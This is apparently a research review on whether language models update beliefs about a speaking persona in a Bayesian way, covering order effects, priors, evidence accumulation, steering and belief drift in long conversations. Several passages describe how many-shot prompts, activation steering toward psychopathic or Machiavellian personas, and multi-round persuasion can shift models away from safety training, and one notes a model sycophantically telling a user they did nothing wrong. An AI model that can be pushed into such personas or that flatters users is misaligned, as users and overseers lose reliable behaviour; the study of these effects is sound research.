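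A Bayesian reader's uncertainty should also shrink at a known rate as data accumulate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The failures over long continuations are weaker evidence than the others, because a model could update correctly almost all the time and still fail in this way. As the paper points out, a model that lapses only occasionally will probably lapse at some point in a long sequence. With a 1% chance of a lapse per flip, 22% of continuations contain one after 25 flips and 63% after 100.

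Either way, the failures undermine the earlier result that a mixture writing its own text ends in each persona as often as that persona's starting weight implies. Without the martingale property, the belief can still settle, but systematic drift may determine where it settles. Such drift is one possible explanation for the "spiritual bliss" conversations. When someone else writes the text, the belief can converge without this property, as long as the evidence keeps favouring the true writer.

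### The price of order dependence

Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent observations can't affect the posterior, because their likelihoods have the same product in any order. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, however, rearranging the same four examples changed a network's accuracy by 10–40%. Part of this effect could be consistent with Bayes' rule, because their training distribution makes some transitions between examples more probable than others. Large models are also sensitive to order in tasks where it should be irrelevant.

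Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction and ask how much it costs. Let $b$ be the ideal forecast, $q_g$ the model's forecast when it reads the data in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its forecasts over all orders. Then

$$\mathrm{E}_g\big[D(b\,\|\,q_g)\big] = D(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J,\qquad J\ge 0.$$

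The left side is the average error from reading the data in one order. It equals the error of the averaged forecast plus a penalty $J$ for relying on a single order. The penalty is zero only if the order makes no difference.

After 256 random binary symbols, the error per prediction was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. Both errors are small, but an ideal reader at that point loses only about 0.003 bits per symbol by not knowing the source exactly. Averaging the 7B model's forecasts over different orderings of the symbols reduced its error to about 0.002 bits. In this sense the model is Bayesian on average, though its forecasts from any single ordering are somewhat off.

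The penalty for order sensitivity varies a lot between tasks. On 1,200 exam questions with eight worked examples each, reordering the examples changed the probability of the correct answer by a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and averaging over orders improved the log loss by only 0.002. When the prompt contained passages of evidence for a factual question, averaging gained 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B exceeds the 0.081 nats that an average reply provides about the "certainly" personas, so order effects can be as large as the evidence a reader is trying to use.

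Chlon and colleagues traced the effect to how transformers, the networks behind current language models, encode each token's position. Restarting the position numbers within each example made Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts vary 21 times less with order. But in a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Order had no effect on small transformers trained from scratch without position information. But position information doesn't always cause large errors. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a transformer with position information, trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, whose forecasts barely changed when its context was rearranged.

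A model's beliefs can converge even if they depend on the order of the evidence, as long as the effect of order on the log odds stays bounded. A shift of one nat in the wrong direction would set the belief about the "certainly" personas back by about 12 replies. Order would prevent convergence only if its effect grew as fast as the evidence. In simple numerical tasks, error falls with more observations. Qwen2.5-7B's error in continuing a numerical series, for example, fell from 0.39 bits after 25 observations to 0.13 bits after 100.

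### Wrong starting points

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied how open models of up to 12 billion parameters predict coin flips. They used 50 wordings of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions) typically gave heads 60–80% regardless of the bias stated in the prompt. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated bias somewhat better, mainly when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%.

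Examples improved the models' forecasts more than descriptions did. Three flips in the prompt made the forecasts noticeably better, and more flips improved them further, although some error remained after 100. Some is unavoidable, because even an ideal forecaster would misjudge a fair coin by about four percentage points on average after 100 flips. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models' errors came mostly from poor priors and that the models updated in a broadly Bayesian way.

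In two-player poker, Llama-3.1-70B had a wrong prior and also neglected evidence. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared 1,084 beliefs the model reported with two ideal answers, one based only on the cards and the other also on the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the answer based on cards alone. The model also showed severe base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common different hands are.

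A wrong prior is the error that harms convergence least. If the list of personas is countable and the true persona has positive weight, a wrong prior violates no condition of the theorems and only delays convergence. The models' preference for heads is an error of this kind, and a few dozen flips largely correct it.

### Evidence that counts for too little

Coins have the advantage of a known answer, but they are far from the sort of inference a reader makes about an author. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, designed a test for ordinary language that needs no outside answer, because it compares a model's probabilities with one another. For two classes $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

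$$\ln\frac{p(c_1\mid x)}{p(c_2\mid x)}-\ln\frac{p(c_1)}{p(c_2)}=\ln\frac{p(x\mid c_1)}{p(x\mid c_2)}.$$

The left side is the observed update, and the right side is the update that the model's own likelihoods imply. In the library example, the classes would be the courteous and the sarcastic clerk, and the evidence would be the word "Obviously". Imran and colleagues measured the quantities in separate runs of the model. Their Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 combinations of class pair, evidence and preceding conversation. They drew these combinations from ten categories.

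The coefficient was positive for every model and mostly rose with size:

| Model | Parameters | Coherence coefficient | Observed update per nat implied | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.14 billion | 0.48 | 0.35 nats | 64% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 nats | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 nats | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 nats | 76% |

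Across all the models, the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size was 0.91. Gupta and colleagues found no benefit from size in the Pythia family, where the larger models were if anything slower to adjust to a biased coin. The results are compatible because the coefficient is itself a correlation, which measures whether a model makes larger updates where it should but not whether its updates are too small overall.

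All the models updated less than half as much as their own likelihoods implied. Imran and colleagues leave the cause open, but found that the shortfall was greater when the evidence was a phrase to which the model assigned low probability. Such phrases can differ in probability for reasons unrelated to the class, and this noise would flatten the measured slope even if the model correctly used the part of the difference that does relate to the class. The study covers only models with at most 15 billion parameters, before post-training.

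If the shortfall is real and constant, it amounts to a learning rate below 1, like the one SafeBayes sets by design. The model would then violate Bayes' rule but still converge, only more slowly. A reader that updates by 0.48 nats for each nat of evidence, and starts with persona A at 1%, would need about 235 typical replies to reach 99%, compared with 113 for an ideal reader. About a quarter of the updates go in the wrong direction. These are harmless if they cancel out over many pieces of evidence, but if they consistently favour one rival persona, the model may converge on that rival.

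#### Forgetting is different

Gupta and colleagues showed models 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips at 25%. The models adapted to the change faster than an ideal reader who assumes the coin's bias is fixed. Their forecasts fitted a modified version of Bayes' rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor $\gamma$ with each new one, so older flips count for less.

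If the same rule applied to personas, the log odds $L_n$ would follow

$$L_n=\gamma L_{n-1}+e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the evidence from reply $n$. With $\gamma$ below 1, the total can never exceed the strongest possible evidence from one reply divided by $1-\gamma$. For the "certainly" personas, some of the fitted values would have these consequences:

| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | A's share if every reply opens with "certainly" | A's share at the average log odds in A's own text |
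|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | at most 98.9% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | at most 96.8% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | at most 68% | 54% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | at most 65% | 53% |

These limits hold however long the text is. Forgetting makes strict lock-in impossible, because lock-in requires evidence to add up without limit. It also makes reversals easy: at Llama-3.1-8B's rate of forgetting, six contrary openings would always bring the odds back to even.

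The limits are much less restrictive when personas differ in many ways. With ten independent habits of this strength, the average log odds at $\gamma=0.88$ would be 6.8 nats, or a 99.9% probability for A. The limits therefore depend heavily on how much evidence real personas provide per example, which researchers have measured separately.

The fitted values may also overstate the forgetting. The coin did change halfway through, so a reader who allowed for changes would be right to discount old flips, just as a reader who expects handovers between personas limits its confidence. A forecast with a fixed memory of this kind also keeps fluctuating even when the coin doesn't change. If forgetting caused all of Qwen2.5-7B's error after Chlon and colleagues' 256 symbols, its $\gamma$ would be roughly 0.94, which means less forgetting than any of the values Gupta and colleagues fitted. Instruction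 tuning lowered $\gamma$ in the Gemma and Llama models and raised it in Mistral, so its effect shows no general pattern either.

*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) also found values below 1 in all its tests with changing sources. It attributes most of the prediction errors to a wrong model of the source, and few to the updating itself. To separate forgetting from a sensible expectation of change, a test would have to use long sequences from an unchanging source and check whether the language model's memory lengthens as evidence of stability grows.

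### Inference that does not reach the forecast

In the mixture description, the forecast follows from the posterior shares. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested in *BayesBench* whether this holds in conversations where evidence arrives one message at a time. They asked seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions during the conversations. They rotated the answers through all the positions to cancel any preference for a particular answer letter.

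In the simplest task, the models received 100 flips of a coin. The smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models often gave probabilities near 0% or 100% for coins that landed heads 25% or 75% of the time. The prompt may partly explain these extreme forecasts, because it asked the models to predict the next flip, and the best single guess for a 75% coin is always heads. Still, if a model used such forecasts to generate more flips of that coin, it would write a higher share of heads than it had read, and those extra heads would raise its forecast for heads further.

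The next task separated what a model infers from what it predicts. The models read 50 film ratings by an unknown user, with the film titles removed, together with a description of four types of user. They then estimated the user's type and predicted the rating of another film. The table gives the average total variation distance from the ideal answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 the largest possible distance:

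| Model | User's type | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

The larger models came closer to the right belief about the user, but their forecasts were further off. Comparing them with the ideal reader is somewhat unfair, because the prompt gave only the average ratings for each type, while the ideal reader knew the full distributions. A model that put nearly all its probability on the average rating would score badly even if it had identified the user correctly. But when the researchers told the models which type they had just judged most likely, several predicted ratings more accurately, so these models had apparently not made full use of their own inference.

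#### The persona-framed tasks

In two further tasks, the hidden quantity included the user's persona rather than the model's. In one, another language model played a patient who described symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a self-diagnosis. The tested model had to judge how urgent the case was. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, while the smallest stayed much closer to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the error in judging urgency hardly changed as the conversation went on. Several models again did better when the question named the inferred style.

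Even with accurate patients, the models put intermediate cases in the extreme categories. They classified 54% to 95% of urgent cases as emergencies, depending on the model.

The other task used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. A simulated poster told the story neutrally, defensively or with self-blame. The style made no significant difference to the models' final verdicts, but the models judged the poster less likely to be at fault when they took part in the conversation than when they read the same facts with neutral acknowledgements in between. This bias was strongest early in the conversation, and the larger models reduced it as the evidence accumulated. When one user apologised, Llama 3B told them they had done nothing wrong, although the facts suggested otherwise.

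That reply then became part of the context. If the model treats its own reassurance as evidence about the dispute, it makes the mistake Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. The experiment can't isolate this cause, because the simulated poster also reworded the facts. Other researchers have studied how beliefs shift over longer, more natural conversations.

The gap between inference and forecast means that the forecast is no longer an average weighted by the posterior. The belief could still converge, but a model certain of the right persona would not be guaranteed to predict like that persona, and Solomonoff's bound on the total error would no longer hold. The multiple-choice answers may also differ from the implicit shares that shape ordinary replies. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that such questions elicit a distribution and do not read out an internal belief. In either case,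 a model's answer to "who is writing?" does not reliably predict what it will write next.

### Belief or copying?

A model can adapt to its context without inferring anything about the source. Transformers contain induction circuits, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of the tokens that followed them. If a network did only this, its output would increasingly resemble the context, and it could look as if the network were converging on a persona.

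With enough data, forecasts alone can't show whether a model is using Bayesian inference or just counting frequencies. Chlon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a simple predictor that uses the observed frequencies. After one example in a task with four symbols, the model was 3.3 bits closer to a Bayesian forecast, because the simple predictor gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. After 256 examples the difference was 0.001 bits, because the two methods then give nearly the same forecast.

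Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, therefore examined the model's internals. They arranged 16 common nouns in either a four-by-four grid or a ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks through the layout, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. A model that only copies would learn each transition separately, whereas a model that forms a belief about the whole layout could predict transitions that haven't occurred yet.

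The model needed more context to adopt the grid, which takes 96 bits to describe, than to adopt the ring, which takes 64. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this as a prior that favours simpler structures. One of their two fits reached the edge of its allowed range, so the size of this preference is uncertain. When the text mixed walks on the grid and the ring equally, the model's internal activity represented both at once, in separate directions.

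To test whether the model uses these representations, they took 200 pairs of contexts, one from each layout, that ended on the same word. They then copied the activity at the last word from the first run into the second. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30, where 0 means no change and 1 means the second run fully adopts the first layout's preference. The layer 30 figure is weak evidence by itself, because activity copied so close to the output almost determines the prediction, whatever it represents.

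From layer 26 on, the copied activity also favoured neighbours whose connection had never appeared in the receiving context, so the model can't have copied those connections from that context. It could still have copied them in the run that supplied the activity, because that run's context contained 1,400 tokens from the other layout and may well have included those connections.

A more general intervention partly avoids this problem. Kowalyshyn and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between grid and ring contexts and added it to the model's activity in new ring contexts. This produced 45% of the full change in preference, while random and mislabelled directions produced 2% or less. Predictions for specific unseen connections were much harder to shift. They conclude that the model uses both local copying and inference about the whole structure, which fits the evidence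 better than either explanation alone.

Copying converges under different conditions. The observed frequencies approach the true ones for any steady source, even one that no persona in the mixture resembles, so a copier can learn to predict a writer that a strict mixture would misjudge. But a copier has no belief about who is writing that could lock in. Experiments that measure only how much contrary text reverses a habit may not distinguish copying from Bayesian updating. After 500 typical replies from A, 100 contrary openings bring the two "certainly" personas back to even odds, and they also bring the observed frequency of "certainly" to exactly 50%. Predictions about behaviour that the text has not yet shown separate the two better. A reader who has inferred a sarcastic clerk from the word "Obviously" expects more insults before seeing one, while a copier does not, because the text contains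 no insult to copy.

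## How fast does evidence for a persona build up in real models?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested Bayesian updating with personas, rather than the coins or numbers most tests use, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which a user quotes a statement and asks "Is the following statement something you would say?", and the assistant answers yes or no as a particular persona would. Then they asked the model about a new statement and recorded the probability it gave to the answer that fitted the persona.

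The five main personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each came with 1,000 statements, half of which the persona would endorse, so a model couldn't succeed just by saying yes. Post-training makes such personas improbable at the start, which leaves room to observe the model's belief in them change. The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

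They also used activation steering to push the models towards or away from each persona. At one layer, they added a multiple of the average difference in activity between texts that fit the persona and texts that don't.

### A formula for the log odds

Bigelow and colleagues treat the choice as one between a persona $c$ and everything else, $c'$. After $N$ examples and steering of strength $m$, the log odds are

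$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the prior log odds, $a$ measures how strongly steering works, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence (in the previous section, $\gamma$ was a rate of forgetting). Steering acts like a change in the prior, since it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the text. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the evidence added by each further example shrinks. At $\alpha=0$, every example adds the same evidence, as for an ideal reader with two fixed personas. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the total evidence grows sublinearly, so each example adds less than the one before.

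Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The sublinear term comes from earlier findings that a model's error on the $n$-th example falls roughly like $n^{-\alpha}$. These errors add up to a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which the researchers use to discount the evidence. This step is loose because the formula also equates the persona's share with the probability of a fitting answer. If the probability of a wrong answer fell towards zero as a power of $N$, the log odds would grow only like the logarithm of $N$. It is safer to treat the exponent as a description of the data than as a consequence of the theory.

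The formula describes the data well. For each combination of model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four constants to 725 averages, one for each pairing of 29 steering strengths with 25 numbers of examples. They then left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results for those. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the crossover points, the correlations were 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 in a check on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

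The fit was looser (0.87) for traits that a model was already likely to express, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 for a task without personas, in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news. Under very strong steering, the pattern no longer held and the answers moved towards 50%. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they appear. The held-out data included new steering strengths but no contexts longer than 128 examples, so they don't test whether the growth continues beyond that length. Each data point was also an average over 100 random sequences of examples, and the researchers note that the formula fits these averages better than the raw results. If the model switched abruptly at a different point in each sequence, the average would still rise smoothly.

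### What sublinear growth implies

With $\gamma=1$ and prior log odds of −6, the persona starts with a share of 0.25%. If every example adds one nat, the share reaches 5% after three examples, 50% after six and 95% after nine. At $\alpha=0.5$ it reaches the same levels after 9, 36 and 81 examples. In both cases the log odds rise from the first example, but the share follows an S-shaped curve because a one-nat change moves it much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Behaviour can therefore change suddenly without a sudden change in the evidence.

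The prior matters much more when evidence grows sublinearly. Doubling the deficit to 12 nats doubles the crossover point at $\alpha=0$, from 6 examples to 12, but quadruples it at $\alpha=0.5$, from 36 to 144. Also at $\alpha=0.5$, steering the model 3 nats towards the persona lowers the crossover from 36 examples to 9, and steering it 3 nats away raises the crossover to 81.

Whether the persona locks in depends on whether the total evidence has a limit, however slowly it grows:

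| Total evidence after $N$ examples, in nats | Crossover from −6 | Crossover from −12 | Final share, starting from −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 6 | 12 | 100% |
| $\sqrt{N}$ | 36 | 144 | 100% |
| $\ln N$ | about 403 | about 163,000 | 100% |
| $5N/(N+5)$, which never exceeds 5 | never | never | 27% |

The first three rows lead to lock-in in the strict sense, although the third would take more text than most context windows hold. In the last row, the persona's probability settles below 50%.

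Curves that stop at 128 examples can't easily show whether the evidence keeps growing or levels off. Suppose the evidence is $15N/(N+54)$, which can never exceed 15 nats. From a prior of −6, it crosses over at 36 examples, just as $\sqrt{N}$ does, and up to 128 examples the two shares never differ by more than about 5 percentage points. With more examples, the $\sqrt{N}$ belief approaches certainty, while the other levels off at 9 nats. This difference hardly affects predictions of the next answer, since 9 nats is already a share of 99.99%. It does affect reversals, because in the saturating case additional supporting text eventually stops making the persona harder to dislodge.

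### A plateau below 100%

An older formula assumes that evidence grows linearly and puts the levelling-off elsewhere. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived it from Bayes' rule. Let $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ be the prior weights of the persona and its rivals, $P_+$ the probability the persona gives to its own examples, and $P_-$ the probability the rivals give to them. After $n$ examples, the probability of another one is

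$$\frac{\rho_+P_+^{Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn}},$$

where $K$ allows for examples that teach the model more or less than expected. Each example adds $K\ln(P_+/P_-)$ nats to the log odds. The posterior goes to certainty, but the probability of fitting behaviour levels off at $P_+$.

If a model's rate of expected answers levels off at 90%, its belief in the persona may be complete, and the persona may give the expected answer only nine times in ten. The belief could instead have stopped at 90%, or 2.2 nats, because the evidence ran out. Something outside the persona mixture, such as a trained refusal, could also be holding the rate down. The answer curve looks the same in all three cases. An experimenter could separate the first two by adding more consistent examples and then measuring how many contrary ones it takes to change the answers. That number should keep rising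 if evidence is still accumulating while the curve is flat. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues can't represent a complete belief with a 90% ceiling, because it equates the persona's share with the answer probability. They avoided the problem by choosing personas that they expected to give the matching answer nearly 100% of the time.

Arora and colleagues tested their formula on small networks trained on the artificial documents of Xie and colleagues, and on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. For the small networks, they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest. Their formula had an average relative error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 to 0.114 for three alternatives without a Bayesian basis. On the real models, the four formulas fitted about equally well, with errors between 0.160 and 0.168, so Arora and colleagues don't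 claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. They also used only the first 90% of each context window, because many of the models got worse near the end of it. None of the formulas includes this practical limit on evidence.

They also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version gave the unwanted personas less prior weight, but the fitted posterior still approached 1 with enough examples. This fits Marks and colleagues' explanation of why prompts with very many examples can overcome safety training. In the small networks, fine-tuning on one source mostly moved the prior, and larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. Training on preferences between texts also changed $P_+$, and so what each source would write, which doesn't fit the view that post-training only resets the prior.

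### A thousand copies of one sentence

Evidence stops accumulating when the context repeats itself. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models a question, then repeated one assertion of a different answer up to 1,000 times. Some models switched to that answer at once, some only after many copies, and some never did.

They prove that the model's forecast must approach a fixed limit as the number of copies grows, assuming an unlimited context window, bounded internal activity, and a common way of encoding position in which only the distance between tokens matters. The limit depends on the question and can favour either answer. An attention head, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens, outputs a weighted average of that information. As the copies multiply, they dominate the average, and because they are identical,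 the average approaches a fixed value. This makes the inputs to the next layer nearly repetitive too, so the same argument applies through the whole network.

In six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, most internal components had nearly settled after 1,000 copies. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 87% to 100% of them had settled within a 10% tolerance, and 34% to 95% within a 1% tolerance. The estimated limit correctly predicted whether the answer would change in 80% to 86% of cases, averaged over the models.

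This saturation is consistent with Bayes' rule. The first assertion gives a reader some evidence, but the thousandth adds little, because someone who has written a sentence 999 times will probably write it again whether or not it is true. A thousand different statements from one persona could each add evidence, but the experiment doesn't test that.

If a network's internal activity is bounded, the log odds between two possible next tokens are bounded too, even when the text is varied. The term $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ therefore can't keep describing a model's yes-or-no answers as $N$ grows. A persona's share could still tend to 1, because the persona itself may have a small chance of giving a different answer each time.

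### Reading the belief from inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the belief in the network's activity. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) began with small networks trained on sources such as biased dice, where they could calculate the exact posterior. Each source had its own vector in the middle layers. After part of a sequence, the activity was close to a weighted average of these vectors, and the weights closely tracked the posterior. When the researchers changed the weights to values they chose, the forecasts moved towards the corresponding mixture.

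They then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of statements by one of three personas (psychopathic, interested in science, or agreeable), followed by the words "Another statement about myself:". From separate lists they computed a vector for each persona, and they expressed the activity at the end of the prompt as a combination of the three vectors, with weights adding up to 1. For the psychopathic statements the results were as follows, with the last row showing the log odds if the weight is taken as a posterior share:

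| Statements read | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the psychopathic persona | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Log odds, in nats | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Growth looks very slow up to 64 statements. The jump at the end is hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues computed the persona vectors from lists of exactly 128 statements, so a new list of that length should land near the vector whether or not the model's belief is complete. For the persona interested in science, the weight reached 1.04, which can't be a probability. The numbers also seem too low, since a reader would need only a few statements like "I don't really care what others think about me" to tell a psychopath from a science enthusiast, but by this measure 16 statements separate the two by only about one nat.

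In lists of 32 statements that mixed psychopathic and scientific ones, the weight rose almost in a straight line with the proportion of psychopathic statements. This result doesn't distinguish a running average of the content from a posterior. A running average would produce a straight line, and a posterior would produce nearly the same thing if the evidence were as weak as the weights suggest, because the S-curve is nearly straight around its middle.

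The link to behaviour is better established. With five personas and the question format of Bigelow and colleagues, the weight on the right persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7 and correlated at 0.92 with the log odds of the answer that fits that persona. Yan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the weight stays lower here because many of the answers are "No". A "Yes" that only one of the five personas would give provides up to 1.6 nats of evidence, while a "No" that four of them would give provides 0.2. They did not intervene on these vectors in the large models, so we don't yet know whether the models use them to select a persona.

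#### Beliefs that go up and down

In persona lists the evidence nearly always points one way, but in stories it can shift. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow and colleagues trained linear readouts on Llama-3.1-8B's activity while it read a story with no question attached. The readouts predicted the model's ratings of the story's mood after each sentence, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model tracks changes in mood without being prompted to. But because a story's mood does change, these results don't show how firmly a model holds a belief about something fixed, such as who is speaking.

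They also found that steering the model towards sadness raised its ratings for anger. If personas work the same way, evidence for one character will also support similar ones, and a formula with two options can't capture this. Kowalyshyn and colleagues extended the sublinear formula to several hypotheses, each with its own prior, strength of evidence and crossover point, but they applied it to word grids and rings, not to characters.

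#### Adopting a persona without its beliefs

A model can also take on a whole character from facts in its context that never name that character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 first-person biographical facts about each of 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. The more facts the model was given, the more often it answered as that person.

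They then checked whether the model's internal representation of truth had changed too. They used a truth probe, a classifier trained to separate true from false statements by the network's internal activity, and found little change. The probe still classified claims as false when they are false today but the person would have believed them. It scored these claims as somewhat less false than claims the person would have rejected, but this effect was about half as large as the one from a full written description of the character. Neutral facts, or facts shuffled between personas, did not produce it.

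This doesn't contradict lock-in, because the posterior is about who is speaking. A network can assign all its probability to Aristotle being the speaker and still represent that the Earth orbits the Sun. It does leave open which persona the model has locked into. An Assistant playing Aristotle would produce much the same text as Aristotle, but might drop the role as soon as the user asked.

### What happens when the examples turn

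None of the fitted curves includes a reversal. Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that fit the persona, and the formula by itself doesn't determine what contrary examples would do. Take a prior of −6 and evidence of $\sqrt{N}$. After 144 consistent examples the persona leads by 6 nats. The number of contrary examples needed to return to even odds then depends on how they count:

| How contrary examples count | Number needed |
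|---|---|
| At full strength, as if a new series had begun | 36 |
| Exactly as much as the earlier examples | about 59 |
| Less and less, because they come late in the text | 180 |

The formula's derivation matches the second row, since it discounts the balance of examples for and against the persona by a factor that depends on the total number of examples. All three rules agree when every example points the same way, so the published fits can't distinguish them. For a model whose evidence builds up sublinearly, the predicted number of opposing examples needed to reverse the persona is therefore uncertain by a factor of five in this example.

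The most direct measurement so far comes from coin tosses. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the weight of a belief as the number of new observations it is worth. For an ideal reader, a record of 64 tosses is worth 64 new ones. The researchers gave nine open models such records, added new tosses favouring one side or the other, and compared how much the old and new tosses contributed to the estimate. The 64 old tosses were worth between 20 and 53 new ones, so newer evidence counted for more. This favours the lower end of the table if models weigh evidence about personas the way they weigh coin tosses. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

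A belief's current forecast was also a poor guide to how much new evidence it would take to change the belief. When a summary gave the same 64 tosses as two totals, it carried as much weight as 9 to 151 new tosses, depending on the model. Steering could produce the same forecast as a record of tosses, but in the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses undid the effect of steering, while a neutral passage did not. In one model with a different architecture, the effect persisted. Two models, or two copies of one model, could therefore give a persona the same share but need very different amounts of contrary text to abandon it.

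Li and colleagues argue that the models retain an answer without the evidence behind it, and reread the text to recover how much weight that evidence carries. When a model first wrote out the number of heads and tails in a reasoning step, the 64 tosses carried as much weight as 58 to 67 new ones, whether they were given as a record or as a summary. The final answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong.

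## Do long conversations fix the persona or shift it?

In the persona experiments so far, researchers filled the context with examples that nearly all pointed to one character. Ordinary long conversations contain weaker and more mixed evidence about the character, and much of their text has nothing to do with who is speaking. Most studies of such conversations find that models shift, but the studies measure quite different things under the names "belief" and "persona".

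### Opinions that change with the context

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task that filled the context, and then asked again. In two of the tasks, another model tried to change the first model's position, either in a debate or by using one of five persuasion techniques over ten rounds. These tasks used questions from 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety-related requests. In the other two, the model worked alone, either reading up to 80,000 words of political writing or researching a political topic on the web, and then answered 51 survey questions on matters such as gun control. To measure behaviour, the researchers had the models choose between actions or tools that each implied a position.

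The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed:

| Model | Debate: stated / behaviour | Reading: stated / behaviour | Research: stated / behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 / 40 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 / 18 | 7 / 16 | 5 / 11 |

When the other model relied on giving information, GPT-5 changed its stated position 73% of the time. Grok 4 changed most after reading, at 27%. These shifts are large, but the safety requests were contested from the start, because one model accepted them and another refused. In debates, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points against its original position on a 0-to-100 agreement scale, and Claude Sonnet 4 moved 19.

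The models' stated positions and behaviour changed by different amounts and at different times. In debates, GPT-5 changed its stated positions more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often. In tests with two to ten rounds of persuasion, stated positions changed early and then levelled off, but behaviour kept changing, so measuring stated positions after a few rounds could miss much of the change in behaviour. The choice of persuasion technique affected what these two models said but had no detectable effect on what they did.

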